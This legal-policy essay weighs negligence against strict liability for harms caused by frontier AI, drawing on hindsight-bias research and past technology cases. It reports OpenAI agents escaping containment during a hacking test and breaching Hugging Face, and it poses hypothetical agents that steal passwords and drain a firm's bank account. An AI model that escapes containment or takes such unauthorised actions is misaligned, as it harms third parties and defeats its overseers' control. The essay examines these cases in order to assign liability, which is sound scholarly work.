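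Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested describing the defendant's choice to jurors without revealing which option the defendant took. Suppose a developer must decide whether its chatbot should discuss chest pain. If it does, some users will get bad advice, and if it refuses, some users will stay at home with a heart attack. Either policy could lead to a lawsuit, so jurors could decide which one was reasonable before learning which one the company chose. But Jolls and colleagues concede that few cases are like this. The approach would not work for a decision to continue a hacking test, because nobody sues a company for stopping one, so jurors would know from the lawsuit that the company had continued.

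Oeberst and Goeckenjan propose giving expert witnesses only the information the defendant had at the time. For the July breach, a security engineer could read the June 27 alarm and the responding staff's notes, with nothing from later dates, and say whether the test should have stopped. Oeberst and Goeckenjan accept that this is impossible in very well-known cases, and it would be hard to find a qualified engineer who has never heard of this breach.

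### Whom the bias helps

Hindsight bias makes careful defendants look careless. Suppose the company from the earlier example buys the monitoring but reasonably declines to spend another $3 million to remove the last 1% chance of a $100 million disaster. If the disaster then happens and the jurors believe the chance was 4%, the precaution appears to be worth $4 million, and they will find the company negligent because of an error of only three percentage points. The company pays the same $100 million it would have paid under strict liability, plus the fees of lawyers and experts who argue about its care. Peters notes that if the bias were extreme, negligence would work much like strict liability.

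This is a reasonable argument for strict liability, mainly because of cost and predictability. If a company will probably have to pay for its accidents anyway, a trial about fault is largely a waste. The experiments suggest that companies would struggle to plan even on that basis, because the bias changes many verdicts but not all of them. In the flood experiment, 43% of the jurors cleared the city on essentially the same evidence that convinced the others it was liable. A developer facing such a jury can't know whether careful work will protect it. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) conclude from a mathematical model that auditors who expect biased judges will probably take too much care.

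Hindsight bias is a much weaker argument when the concern is compensating victims, because the bias helps them win. Under Premise 3, courts' mistakes distort precautions or leave victims unpaid, and hindsight bias can only support the claim about precautions. The burden of proof and the shortage of independent experts favor defendants, so the bias partly offsets them. Peters therefore warns that correcting only the bias could make the overall result worse. In one California study that Peters cites, only one in ten patients injured by negligence filed a claim. People harmed with the help of an AI model may sue even less often, since some will never learn that a model was involved.

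Scholars who worry about hindsight bias have mostly wanted to protect defendants from it. Rachlinski favored giving more weight to industry custom, and Jolls and colleagues suggested studying a higher burden of proof for plaintiffs. Among the proposals Peters surveys, only Korobkin and Ulen's includes wider use of strict liability, and it also suggests relying more on safety regulation. The experiments therefore support a legal safe harbor for frontier developers about as strongly as they support strict liability.

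### Existing safeguards and real verdicts

Rachlinski argues that courts noticed hindsight bias long before psychologists measured it. They usually exclude evidence that the defendant made repairs after the accident, and they dismiss suits in which the bad outcome is the only evidence of negligence. Deferring to custom has a similar effect, especially in medical malpractice cases, where following it is traditionally a full defense. Courts also refuse to hold a company's directors liable for merely negligent business decisions.

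Frontier developers benefit less from these rules than doctors or directors do, because they have few settled customs and no court has given them the medical profession's special treatment. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would also weaken the protection against suits based on a bad outcome alone, because a family could reach the jury by showing what the chatbot did. The benefit to families may well justify this, but the rule would center the trial on the most upsetting fact in the case and have jurors reason backwards from it.

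Evidence from real verdicts suggests that hindsight bias does not dominate trials. In one study that Peters cites, doctors won 58% of the malpractice cases that their insurer's consultants had called indefensible. In another, anesthesiologists reviewed 12 scenarios based on real trials and clearly disagreed with the jury in five. In four of those five, the jury had cleared a doctor whose care the anesthesiologists thought inappropriate. Juries with a strong hindsight bias and nothing to offset it would instead have held doctors liable for appropriate care.

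Doctors are popular defendants, though, and AI companies may not be. Peters also cites a study of Delaware jurors who had heard injury claims against businesses. Four out of five thought people are too quick to sue, which suggests that some of the sympathy extends to companies, or did in the early 1990s. No experiment described here had an AI developer as the defendant, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a jury would do with one. Rachlinski and Wistrich say no study of judges gives a usable estimate of how many real cases misjudgment skews. Kamin and Rachlinski did not test the effect of deliberation, and Lempert thinks jurors who discuss the bias might partly correct for it.

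### Foreseeability under strict liability

Strict liability removes the breach question, which hindsight bias distorts most, but judges would still have to consider foreseeability. It is part of the *Restatement (Third)* test for abnormally dangerous activities, which a judge would probably first apply in a suit over a serious accident. Rachlinski found that courts guard against hindsight bias better when juries decide than when judges do. For example, judges have held trustees liable for investments that only later looked imprudent. Judges seem to notice the bias more easily in other people. A mistaken ruling that an entire activity is abnormally dangerous would also affect many more companies than one mistaken verdict.

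The jury considers foreseeability again when it decides whether the harm was close enough to the risk for the defendant to be responsible. Peters gives the example of *Davis v. Lhim* (1983), in which a psychiatric patient fatally shot his mother as she tried to stop him from firing a shotgun. The only evidence of a threat to her was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier, saying he kept "threatening his mother for money." A Michigan appeals court held that she was a foreseeable victim. Researchers who studied the case suspect that hindsight influenced the decision.

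Hindsight bias is a greater concern with punitive damages. Lempert argues that hindsight matters more when the purpose is to punish than when it is to manage risk, because it is unjust to punish someone for conduct that did not look reckless at the time. Even under strict liability, a company could face a trial over recklessness whenever the plaintiff asked for punitive damages, and Weil's proposal for near-catastrophes would encourage plaintiffs to ask. In those cases, however, hindsight could help the developer. Jurors would know that a small accident had happened but the catastrophe had not, and people tend to underestimate how likely an outcome was when they know it did not occur.

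### When the developer published a warning

Frontier developers are unusual defendants because they publish detailed accounts of what might go wrong with their products. If a company's safety report describes a dozen dangers and one of them happens, the plaintiff's lawyer will read the paragraph about it aloud. It will sound like a prediction, as the emergency room note did in *Davis v. Lhim*, and the jurors will have little reason to think about the 11 dangers that did not occur. The warning is relevant because it shows that the company had thought about the danger, but it does not show that the danger was likely enough to justify the precaution the plaintiff wanted.

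The June 27 alarm raises a similar problem, because knowing what followed makes it easy to see that OpenAI should have stopped the test. To judge the decision more fairly, a court would need to know how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless. Pausing for every such alarm would have disrupted testing very little if the monitoring tool raised one a month, but would have ended the testing program if it raised fifty a day. OpenAI can presumably count its alarms, so both sides could argue from the records instead of from how obvious the alarm looks now.

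Records made before an accident can also protect a careful company, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. Lempert imagines a vaccine that doctors have given 20 million times, with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses. A well-established rate like that may keep jurors from exaggerating the risk. Frontier developers rarely have comparable figures for their worst risks. METR's agreement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026 would help Anthropic in court, but "low" is not a number, and jurors who know about a disaster would have to decide what it meant.

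Under negligence, a developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage frank written warnings. A company that never looked for a danger has no such document for the plaintiff to quote, although its failure to look may also be negligent. California's SB 53 only partly prevents this. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to discourage warnings, because the developer would owe compensation whether or not it foresaw the accident. Its warnings could then hurt it mainly by supporting a claim for punitive damages.

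## Whether the decision to build or release a model can be negligent

A plaintiff suing over the Hugging Face breach can name precautions that OpenAI should have taken, such as stopping the test or running its monitors. In some other AI accidents, the developer may have run every known test before the model did something harmful that nobody predicted, and no expert may be able to describe a precaution that would have helped. Weil bases the strongest version of the case against negligence on accidents like these.

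### The question Weil says courts won't ask

Weil expects courts to judge an AI company by its precautions, not by whether building or releasing the model was worth the danger, just as they judge an SUV driver without asking whether the trip was worth its danger.

Weil's *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished paper from July 2026, goes further. As Ramakrishnan reports it, Weil argues that negligence concerns only marginal precautions, the extra steps a defendant could have added to what it was already doing, so it cannot reach the decision to do something that is very dangerous even when done carefully. Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on AI failures that come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent," which appear in training without anyone having designed them.

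The argument relies on a distinction from economics between care level (how carefully someone does something) and activity level (how much of it they do). Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is a bit nicer. Even if he drives perfectly, every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. But few judges, if any, would let a jury hold him liable on the ground that the view was not worth the risk.

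Suppose the detour adds 20 miles, each mile imposes five cents of expected harm on other people, and the driver would pay 50 cents for the view. The detour's expected harm is a dollar, twice what the view is worth to him, so he should take the short road. Under negligence he takes the detour, because a careful driver owes nothing to the people he hits. Under strict liability he would pay for that harm, a dollar on average, so he would take the short road.

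Shavell argues that courts leave such choices alone because working out the right amount of an activity is beyond their competence. To find this driver negligent, a court would have to know what the scenery was worth to him. Strict liability needs no such finding, because the driver himself weighs the value of the drive against the harm he expects it to cause.

A court judging the release of a model would have to know what the model was worth to the company and its users, as well as how dangerous it was. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an April 2024 interview, Weil told Filan he wants companies to hold a system back if they aren't confident it is safe, perhaps for six months until better tools exist for inspecting models. If courts treat the decision whether to delay release as a choice about activity level, a jury will rarely consider it.

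### Ramakrishnan's reply

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread the law. Releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk could be described as releasing models too often, but it is at least as natural to call it careless. Many risky choices can be described either way. For example, driving at night with one headlight could be called driving too much at night or driving carelessly.

Weil's six-month wait could easily be described as either a release decision or a precaution. Like a monitor, a delay costs money and lowers risk, so a jury could count its cost as the burden (B) in the Hand formula. The jury would lack a decent estimate of the risk under either description.

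Ramakrishnan also argues that courts already ask whether a defendant should have done something at all. The best American example is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). Catherine Lance took Redux, an appetite suppressant, for several months in 1997 and died of pulmonary hypertension in 2004. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Redux in April 1996 with a prominent warning about that disease, and the drug left the American market in September 1997. Lance's mother claimed that no careful company would have sold the drug, and she did not challenge the label.

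Wyeth's defense was very close to the argument from courts' limits. It told the trial court that judges and juries lacked the "requisite knowledge, resources, or societal mandate" for such a decision. The trial court threw the case out, but the state's highest court voted four to two to let it proceed, as Courthouse News reported. The majority described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum, from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to not selling the product. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone."

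The ruling also helps plaintiffs who cannot propose a safer design. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that someone who challenges a product's design must usually show a reasonable alternative design, which a person hurt by behavior that nobody can explain cannot do. According to Mondaq's *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania majority noted that the court had never made a safer alternative an absolute requirement for such claims.

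Lance's case would still be a poor fit for most AI suits. Lance claimed that Redux was too harmful for anyone to use, which is not true of a model that millions of people find useful. The warning on the Redux label also showed that Wyeth knew of the danger, whereas a developer surprised by its model's behavior would not have known. And the court only allowed the claim to proceed, without deciding whether Wyeth had been negligent.

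Wyeth had also relied on a rule from the *Restatement (Second)* that exempts careful sellers from strict liability for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe with present knowledge. The standard example is the old rabies vaccine, which could do severe harm but treated a disease that was always fatal. The majority answered that the rule assumes a product with a net benefit for somebody, as Bexis (2014) notes on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies. The rule is awkward for Weil, because it treats a useful product's unavoidable danger as a reason against strict liability. But it concerns people who took the product themselves, usually on a doctor's advice, and Weil worries most about strangers who never chose to deal with an AI company.

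Ramakrishnan's other example is the House of Lords' *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club hit a ball out of the ground and struck a woman named Stone, who was in the road about 100 yards away. The top of the fence stood 17 feet above the pitch, and players had hit a ball into the road about six times in more than 30 years, according to Casebriefs' *Bolton v. Stone*. The judges thought an accident was foreseeable but very unlikely, and Stone lost. Lord Reid added that if a club could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all." On that view, reasonable care may require someone to give up the activity, at least in that place. Lord Reid considered the case borderline, according to The Daily Star's *Cricket in the Dock*.

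Neither defendant lost on the point that interests Ramakrishnan, so the two cases support a principle but are weaker evidence of how a court would rule. Still, Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision whether to act at all is too strong.

A juror would probably not notice the distinction anyway. California judges tell jurors that a person can be negligent "by acting or by failing to act," and ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Ramakrishnan expects such a jury to have little patience with a developer who argues that nobody could have prevented its model's behavior. The developer would invite punitive damages by admitting that it released something dangerous it could not control.

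Ramakrishnan looked for an AI developer that had answered a complaint about a misbehaving model by arguing that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In its answer to the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, OpenAI instead says that it tested its GPT-4o model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed. These answers are limited evidence of what developers believe, because a developer who sincerely thought that nobody could have foreseen an accident would also plead that it had taken reasonable care.

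### When the judge declines to ask

Jurors don't apply these instructions if the judge ends the case first. A judge can end a single suit by ruling that no reasonable jury could find a breach. A no-duty ruling is broader, because it means that defendants in that kind of case owe no duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), for example, California's supreme court held that employers owe no duty to keep their workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but worried about how liability would affect the community.

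A comment in the *Restatement (Third)* discusses no-duty rulings in cases where a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent. Under the comment, a judge may properly consider the competing social concerns and the groups affected. A suit claiming that a company should never have built its model closely fits that description. The comment, which Ramakrishnan's own footnotes cite, is the best support for Weil's prediction.

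Ramakrishnan replies that judges dismiss such claims partly out of respect for ordinary social norms. People accept that careful drivers take detours, but not that a company may release a potentially dangerous system because its behavior is hard to predict. If a model urged a child to kill himself or stole someone's property, Ramakrishnan doubts that many courts would keep the case from a jury.

That is persuasive for those examples. But Ramakrishnan also counts no-duty rulings among the advantages of negligence. He thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse suits early, so that fear of liability doesn't keep useful abilities from the public. A model that is good at hacking also helps people defend their networks. Judges who take this advice won't confine it to the suits Ramakrishnan has in mind. A developer whose model broke into a hospital would argue that the same model finds and fixes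 holes in hospital software, and some judges would agree that a jury shouldn't weigh those benefits against the harm.

### A fault the developer knew about

Suppose a company discovers that in one of every 10,000 long tasks, its new agent tries to collect passwords it doesn't need. Engineers spend a month looking for the cause and cannot find it. The company releases the agent anyway, and the agent empties a small firm's bank account.

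Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger here. The company resembles a driver who knows that his brakes sometimes fail, has had three mechanics look at them, and drives to work anyway. The question is whether he should drive with those brakes, not how much he drives. The plaintiff can also name precautions without knowing what caused the fault. The company could have kept the agent away from payment systems, offered it only to a few customers who knew about the problem, or delayed the release.

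Releasing a model with a known fault is not always careless, though. Suppose that one in 100 of the agent's attempted thefts succeeds, that each success causes an average loss of $50,000, and that customers give the agent 100 million long tasks. The company should expect about 100 thefts and $5 million of losses. If it could have fixed the fault only by delaying the release, at a cost of $20 million, a jury using the Hand formula should find it not negligent. The 100 victims would then bear the $5 million even though the jury had applied the formula correctly. Most AI models also have known faults that nobody can fully explain, such as a tendency to invent facts, so a plaintiff would have to show that this one was serious enough to justify a delay.

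### A fault no test could have found

Suppose the company ran every known test and found nothing. Six months after release, the agent starts stealing passwords, but only when thousands of copies work together for weeks, which no laboratory could have reproduced. Because reasonable care depends on what was knowable at the time, a jury that follows its instructions should find for the company. The rule in *Lance* requires that the company knew or should have known of the risk, and Stone lost even though the injury was foreseeable.

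A plaintiff could reply that the company knew in general that models surprise their makers. As evidence, the plaintiff could read the jury AI companies' own accounts of their models, on which Porcaro relies. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the size of the general risk. If a company thought there was a one in ten chance of a serious hidden fault, jurors could judge its decision to take that risk without knowing what the fault was. If the chance was one in a million and the model was useful, releasing it was reasonable. A plaintiff can't prove that a particular release was careless just by citing an admission that applies equally to every released model.

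So Weil is right that negligence law leaves some of these victims without compensation. But in this example the court can define reasonable care, and the company met that standard. The case for making the company pay anyway therefore has to rest on fairness and incentives.

Such cases should become rarer as developers learn from accidents what to look for. After the first thefts, every developer would know that large groups of agents can behave this way, and a company that released a similar agent without checking for this behavior would be in much the same position as one that knew about the fault. This would not help the first victims, and it would protect later ones only if new models fail in familiar ways.

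At the start of a lawsuit, the court will not know whether testing could have found the fault. The developer will say that no test could have, and the plaintiff will have to prove otherwise unless the court adopts something like Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

### A model that never left the company

*Lance* concerns selling, so it is of little use against a company that only trained and tested a model. *Bolton v Stone* is a closer match, because the cricket club was playing on its own ground and Stone had nothing to do with the game. Hugging Face had nothing to do with OpenAI's hacking test either, and one of the two models in that test was unreleased. If a company can't run such a test on a network with a route to the internet without substantial risk, Lord Reid's reasoning suggests it should run the test somewhere else or not at all. A jury could decide that question, because the answer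 depends on the network rather than the inner workings of the model.

It became easier to argue that a decision to build or release a model was negligent after OpenAI's agents first escaped in July. That escape might have been a surprise, but it showed the company that its containment could fail, so a decision to resume testing afterwards was a decision about a known risk. The agents escaped again in September.

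Whether a company should have trained the model at all is a much harder question. Developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so jurors would have to judge the risk of abilities that did not exist when the company made its decision. A finding of negligence would also imply that every other company doing similar training was negligent. Most judges would probably decline to let a jury decide whether the training itself was negligent, as Weil predicts. Strict liability faces one fewer obstacle here because the developer still possesses the model. But before calling the training abnormally dangerous, a judge would have to weigh the risks of the whole activity, which is very close to the question the judge had declined to give the jury.

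## How courts have judged care in earlier new technologies

Most judges would probably not let a jury judge a company's decision to train a model, but courts have let juries judge the makers and users of many other new machines. Defenders of negligence rely heavily on that record. Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, describes negligence and products liability as flexible doctrines with "a long history of redressing harms caused by novel activities and technologies." Courts do have that history, but in several of its best-known episodes they decided who had to pay long before anyone had worked out what careful practice was.

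### Steam boilers

In February 1864 a steam boiler exploded at a paper mill in Schuylerville, New York, and flew through several buildings belonging to a neighbor named Losee. An English court soon afterwards held a mill owner liable without fault for water that escaped from a reservoir. Losee hoped for the same treatment, but New York's judges refused in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," Judge Robert Earl wrote, reasoning that everyone accepts some danger in exchange for the benefits of industry. Losee would have to prove that the people running the mill had been careless.

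Earl's opinion contains almost nothing about how a careful person runs a boiler. In a companion case, Losee sued the boiler's makers, claiming they had used poor, brittle iron. He lost because he had no contract with them, so again no court had to say what good boilermaking required.

Legislators, insurers and engineers, rather than courts, worked out what care steam boilers required. In 1838 Congress passed a steamboat law that treated a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner proved otherwise, which is close to the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. Boats kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress added federal inspectors, pressure tests and licensed engineers. On land, insurers began inspecting boilers in the 1860s. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed rules, and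 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a national code about ten years after the disaster.

Engineers took roughly forty years after Losee's case to write a stable standard for boilers. In the meantime, juries deciding boiler cases had to rely on whatever the engineers who testified told them. The engineers also had an advantage that AI researchers don't have, because steam behaved the same way in 1914 as in 1873.

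### Motor cars

Some early plaintiffs wanted courts to treat cars like dangerous animals, whose owners are liable for harm however careful they were. A Georgia appeals court rejected this in *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), saying the real danger was "the ferocity of those who drive them." Negligence worked well for judging drivers because speeding and inattention are easy to understand, jurors increasingly drove cars themselves, and legislatures set speed limits and rules of the road.

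Judges did less well when they tried to write the rules themselves. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), about a truck driver killed at a railroad crossing, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is close must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that hardly anybody did this, and that a train could arrive while the driver was getting back in. The Supreme Court went back to letting juries decide whether a driver had taken reasonable care. A judge's fixed rule for testing AI agents would probably fail sooner, because AI agents are less familiar than railroad crossings were.

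Courts took longer to deal with carmakers. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel collapsed and the driver was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the bad wood. Cardozo, then on New York's highest court, held that Buick owed a duty of care to people who would use the car, even if they had bought it from a dealer. He limited *Losee v. Clute*, which the boilermakers had won, to its own facts.

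The design of a whole car is harder to judge than an inspection, and courts avoided judging it for another fifty years. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer had no duty to design a car that protected its occupants in a crash, reasoning that crashing was not a car's intended purpose. Another federal appeals court disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), and most courts eventually followed it. Congress had authorized federal safety standards for cars in 1966.

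This history gives Weil some support. For decades courts examined small precautions at the factory but declined to ask whether the product itself was needlessly dangerous. They eventually did ask, which supports Ramakrishnan, but too late to help people injured in the 1940s.

### Aircraft

The law of aviation went the other way, from strict liability toward negligence. In 1922 a group that drafts model state laws proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and about twenty states passed such laws. The American Law Institute took the same view in the first *Restatement*, in 1938. It treated aviation "in its present stage of development" as ultrahazardous because even a well-built, properly maintained and carefully flown plane could fall on people who had nothing to do with it.

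Passengers, who had chosen to fly, usually had to prove negligence, and at first this was difficult. In *Wilson v. Colonial Air Transport* (1932), a plane's engine failed soon after takeoff. Massachusetts' highest court refused to treat the accident itself as evidence of carelessness, because too little was known about why engines failed. By 1967, in *Cox v. Northwest Airlines*, a federal appeals court was willing to infer negligence from a crash. An airliner had gone down in the Pacific with no survivors and no known cause, and the airline lost even though it showed that it had trained the crew and maintained the plane.

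*Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987) completed the shift from strict liability to negligence for ground damage in Washington State. A small plane with a newly converted engine lost power and came down on the Crosbys' property in Seattle. The trial judge applied strict liability, but the state's supreme court sent the case back for a trial on negligence. It reasoned that flying had become common and that reasonable care could control its risks. By then, only six states still had strict liability statutes for ground damage. However, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second)* had kept strict liability for such damage ten years earlier.

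The federal government has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since the 1920s, and its investigators publish the causes of crashes. A jury in a 1980s case like Crosby's could also compare the pilot's conduct with detailed regulations and decades of accident reports. Frontier AI has only a few published investigations of single incidents, such as METR's review of the Hugging Face breach.

Nobody knows whether a negligence rule would have worked badly for ground damage in 1938, because the places with strict liability didn't try one. But victims would have had to prove what went wrong inside a machine that even engineers didn't fully understand, and *Wilson* suggests that many would have failed.

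### Prescription drugs

Drugs are a better comparison for frontier models than boilers are, because drug companies, like AI developers, sell products whose effects they can't fully explain and have to discover by testing. Since 1938 American law has required companies to show the FDA that new drugs are safe, and since 1962 that they work. Courts added a general duty to warn doctors about dangers the company knew or should have known about.

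Juries have had some success applying the standard of reasonable care to product testing. Richardson-Merrell sold MER/29, a cholesterol drug, from 1960 to 1962, and some patients developed cataracts. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell* (1967), a California appeals court upheld a verdict against the company, including punitive damages. The jury had heard that the company saw eye damage in its test animals and gave the FDA false information. Jurors needed an expert to explain the animal studies, but they could judge for themselves that hiding the results was wrong.

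In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against a drug company whose warning label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method that the label warned about but did not forbid. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider the FDA's approval but that it did not settle whether the warning was adequate, and they found Wyeth negligent. Even after seventy years of federal drug review, a company that had satisfied the expert regulator could not be sure that a jury would agree.

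The worst failure concerned causation. Merrell Dow stopped selling Bendectin, the drug in *Daubert*, in 1983 because lawsuits had made it too expensive to sell, although the evidence against the drug was weak. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Strict liability would not have prevented this mistake, and it would have taken away the company's other defense, that it had been careful.

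### Software, where no standard emerged

Software is about the closest earlier technology to frontier AI, and courts never settled what reasonable care requires of a programmer. In 1979, in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to recognize a tort of "computer malpractice," reasoning that an activity does not carry greater liability just because it is technically complex, and few later plaintiffs did much better.

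In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball describes a "liability wall" that protects software developers. Most tort law concerns physical harm, buyers accept contracts in which the seller disclaims nearly all responsibility, and lawyers have had trouble defining a developer's standard of care. Ball also sees signs that this protection is weakening, including suits over a Snapchat filter that displayed its user's speed, which some drivers used while speeding. Georgia's supreme court held in 2022 that Snap had a duty to use reasonable care in designing the filter. The ruling let a case continue but did not specify what a reasonably careful design would have been.

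In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi argues that a standard of care is missing because experts disagree about how to write good software and their methods keep changing. Choi had earlier proposed holding software developers to the same customary standard as doctors.

Few software cases have tested whether juries can understand code. Between 1985 and 1987, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, contributed to massive overdoses of six patients, some of whom died. The lawsuits settled, so no jury decided what the programmers should have done.

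In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma jury heard a software case after a Camry sped out of control and its passenger died. An engineer who had spent months reading Toyota's source code testified that a fault in it could leave the throttle open. Toyota blamed the driver. The jurors awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted recklessly, and the company settled before they could consider punitive damages. The jurors were evidently willing to decide a dispute about complicated code. It is less clear whether they decided correctly, because NASA engineers had examined Toyota's electronics for federal regulators two years earlier and found no such flaw.

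On the whole, the software cases reflect the kinds of harm and the contracts involved more than what jurors can understand. That helps a family suing over a suicide but disadvantages Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt.

### Vaccines and nuclear power, where legislatures stepped in

In the early 1980s parents began suing the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, many of them claiming that it had caused brain damage. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), only nine product liability suits were filed over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s there were more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

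Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A person with a listed injury applies to a special federal court and doesn't have to prove negligence or a defect. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. In return, manufacturers received strong protection against ordinary lawsuits, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the act blocks claims that a vaccine was badly designed.

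Many of the suits relied on strict products liability or inadequate warnings, and the main scientific dispute was whether the vaccine caused brain damage at all. Later research mostly found that it didn't. The litigation therefore doesn't prove, as people sometimes claim, that courts couldn't judge a vaccine maker's care. As with Bendectin, holding companies liable without proof of fault would have made the situation worse unless something also limited what they owed.

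Nuclear power is an odder case because Congress acted before there had been a serious accident to sue over. A 1957 government study estimated that a bad reactor accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million. That year, the Price–Anderson Act promised $500 million of public money on top of the insurance and capped total liability at their sum. In 1966 Congress required operators to waive most of their defenses in a sufficiently serious accident, so victims would no longer have to prove negligence. The system now relies mainly on a pool that reactor owners pay into after an accident.

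Residents suing over the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had to show that the plant's operators had breached a duty of care, because the accident was not serious enough under the government's definition to remove that requirement. A federal appeals court defined the duty by federal limits on radiation releases, so jurors would not have needed to decide how a careful engineer runs a reactor.

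Congress removed the need to prove fault for vaccine injuries and the worst nuclear accidents, and limited what companies might owe. This gives some support to strict liability for residual risk, but campaigners who want strict liability for AI rarely propose a cap on what companies would owe. Ball suggests that insurance schemes like the nuclear one may eventually suit catastrophic AI risks, once people understand those risks better.

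### What a verdict leaves unsaid

A verdict usually resolves only a dispute between two parties and does not set a general rule, so it is a mistake to treat verdicts as evidence that courts routinely set standards of care for new technology. The social media trials of 2026 show how little a verdict can establish about reasonable care.

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, arguing that they had designed their services to be addictive and harmed her as a child. The case went to the jury only on negligence because the judge decided that social media platforms are not products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2026) had also rejected Meta's argument that the whole suit was barred by Section 230, the federal law protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Earlier orders had removed some of the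 platforms' features from the case under Section 230.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains everything the jury decided about Meta's liability. In slightly simplified wording, the seven questions were:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous for a minor using it in a foreseeable way?
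4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
5. Did Meta fail to warn adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes each time. They deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). According to the Daily Journal, they voted 10 to 2 on negligent design, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, and $3 million in punitive damages.

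The verdict form doesn't identify what was careless. It could have been the endless scrolling, the autoplaying videos, the notifications, or all of them together, and different jurors could have had different features in mind. A company that wanted to run a careful version of Instagram would learn from the verdict that it should warn young users, but almost nothing about which features to remove. Another jury could hear the same evidence and clear Meta without contradicting any rule.

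Appeals sometimes fill this gap. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). But a higher court could decide the appeal entirely on Section 230 or free speech, without addressing careful design. The other big verdict against Meta, reached the same week as this one, had little to do with reasonable care. A jury in Santa Fe found that the company had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law (MLex), and the penalty was $375 million (Good Morning America, 2026).

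This matters more for premise 3 than for premise 2. Premise 2 is about whether courts can reliably decide if a company was careful, and a jury can do that without writing a rule for the industry. Premise 3 is about how companies respond, so the lack of a stated rule is a real weakness there. The evidence for premise 2 is also limited. The doctors who reviewed malpractice files could compare juries' decisions with those of experts, but nobody has done this for boilers or social media. The record therefore shows that juries reach decisions about new technology, but gives very little evidence of how often they are right.

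### Tesla's Autopilot in front of a jury

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

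In a pretrial order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) listed the claims against Tesla as strict products liability, including for defective design, and negligent misrepresentation. So the jury did not decide whether Tesla had been negligent in designing Autopilot. It found that Tesla had sold a car "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage" (*Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*).

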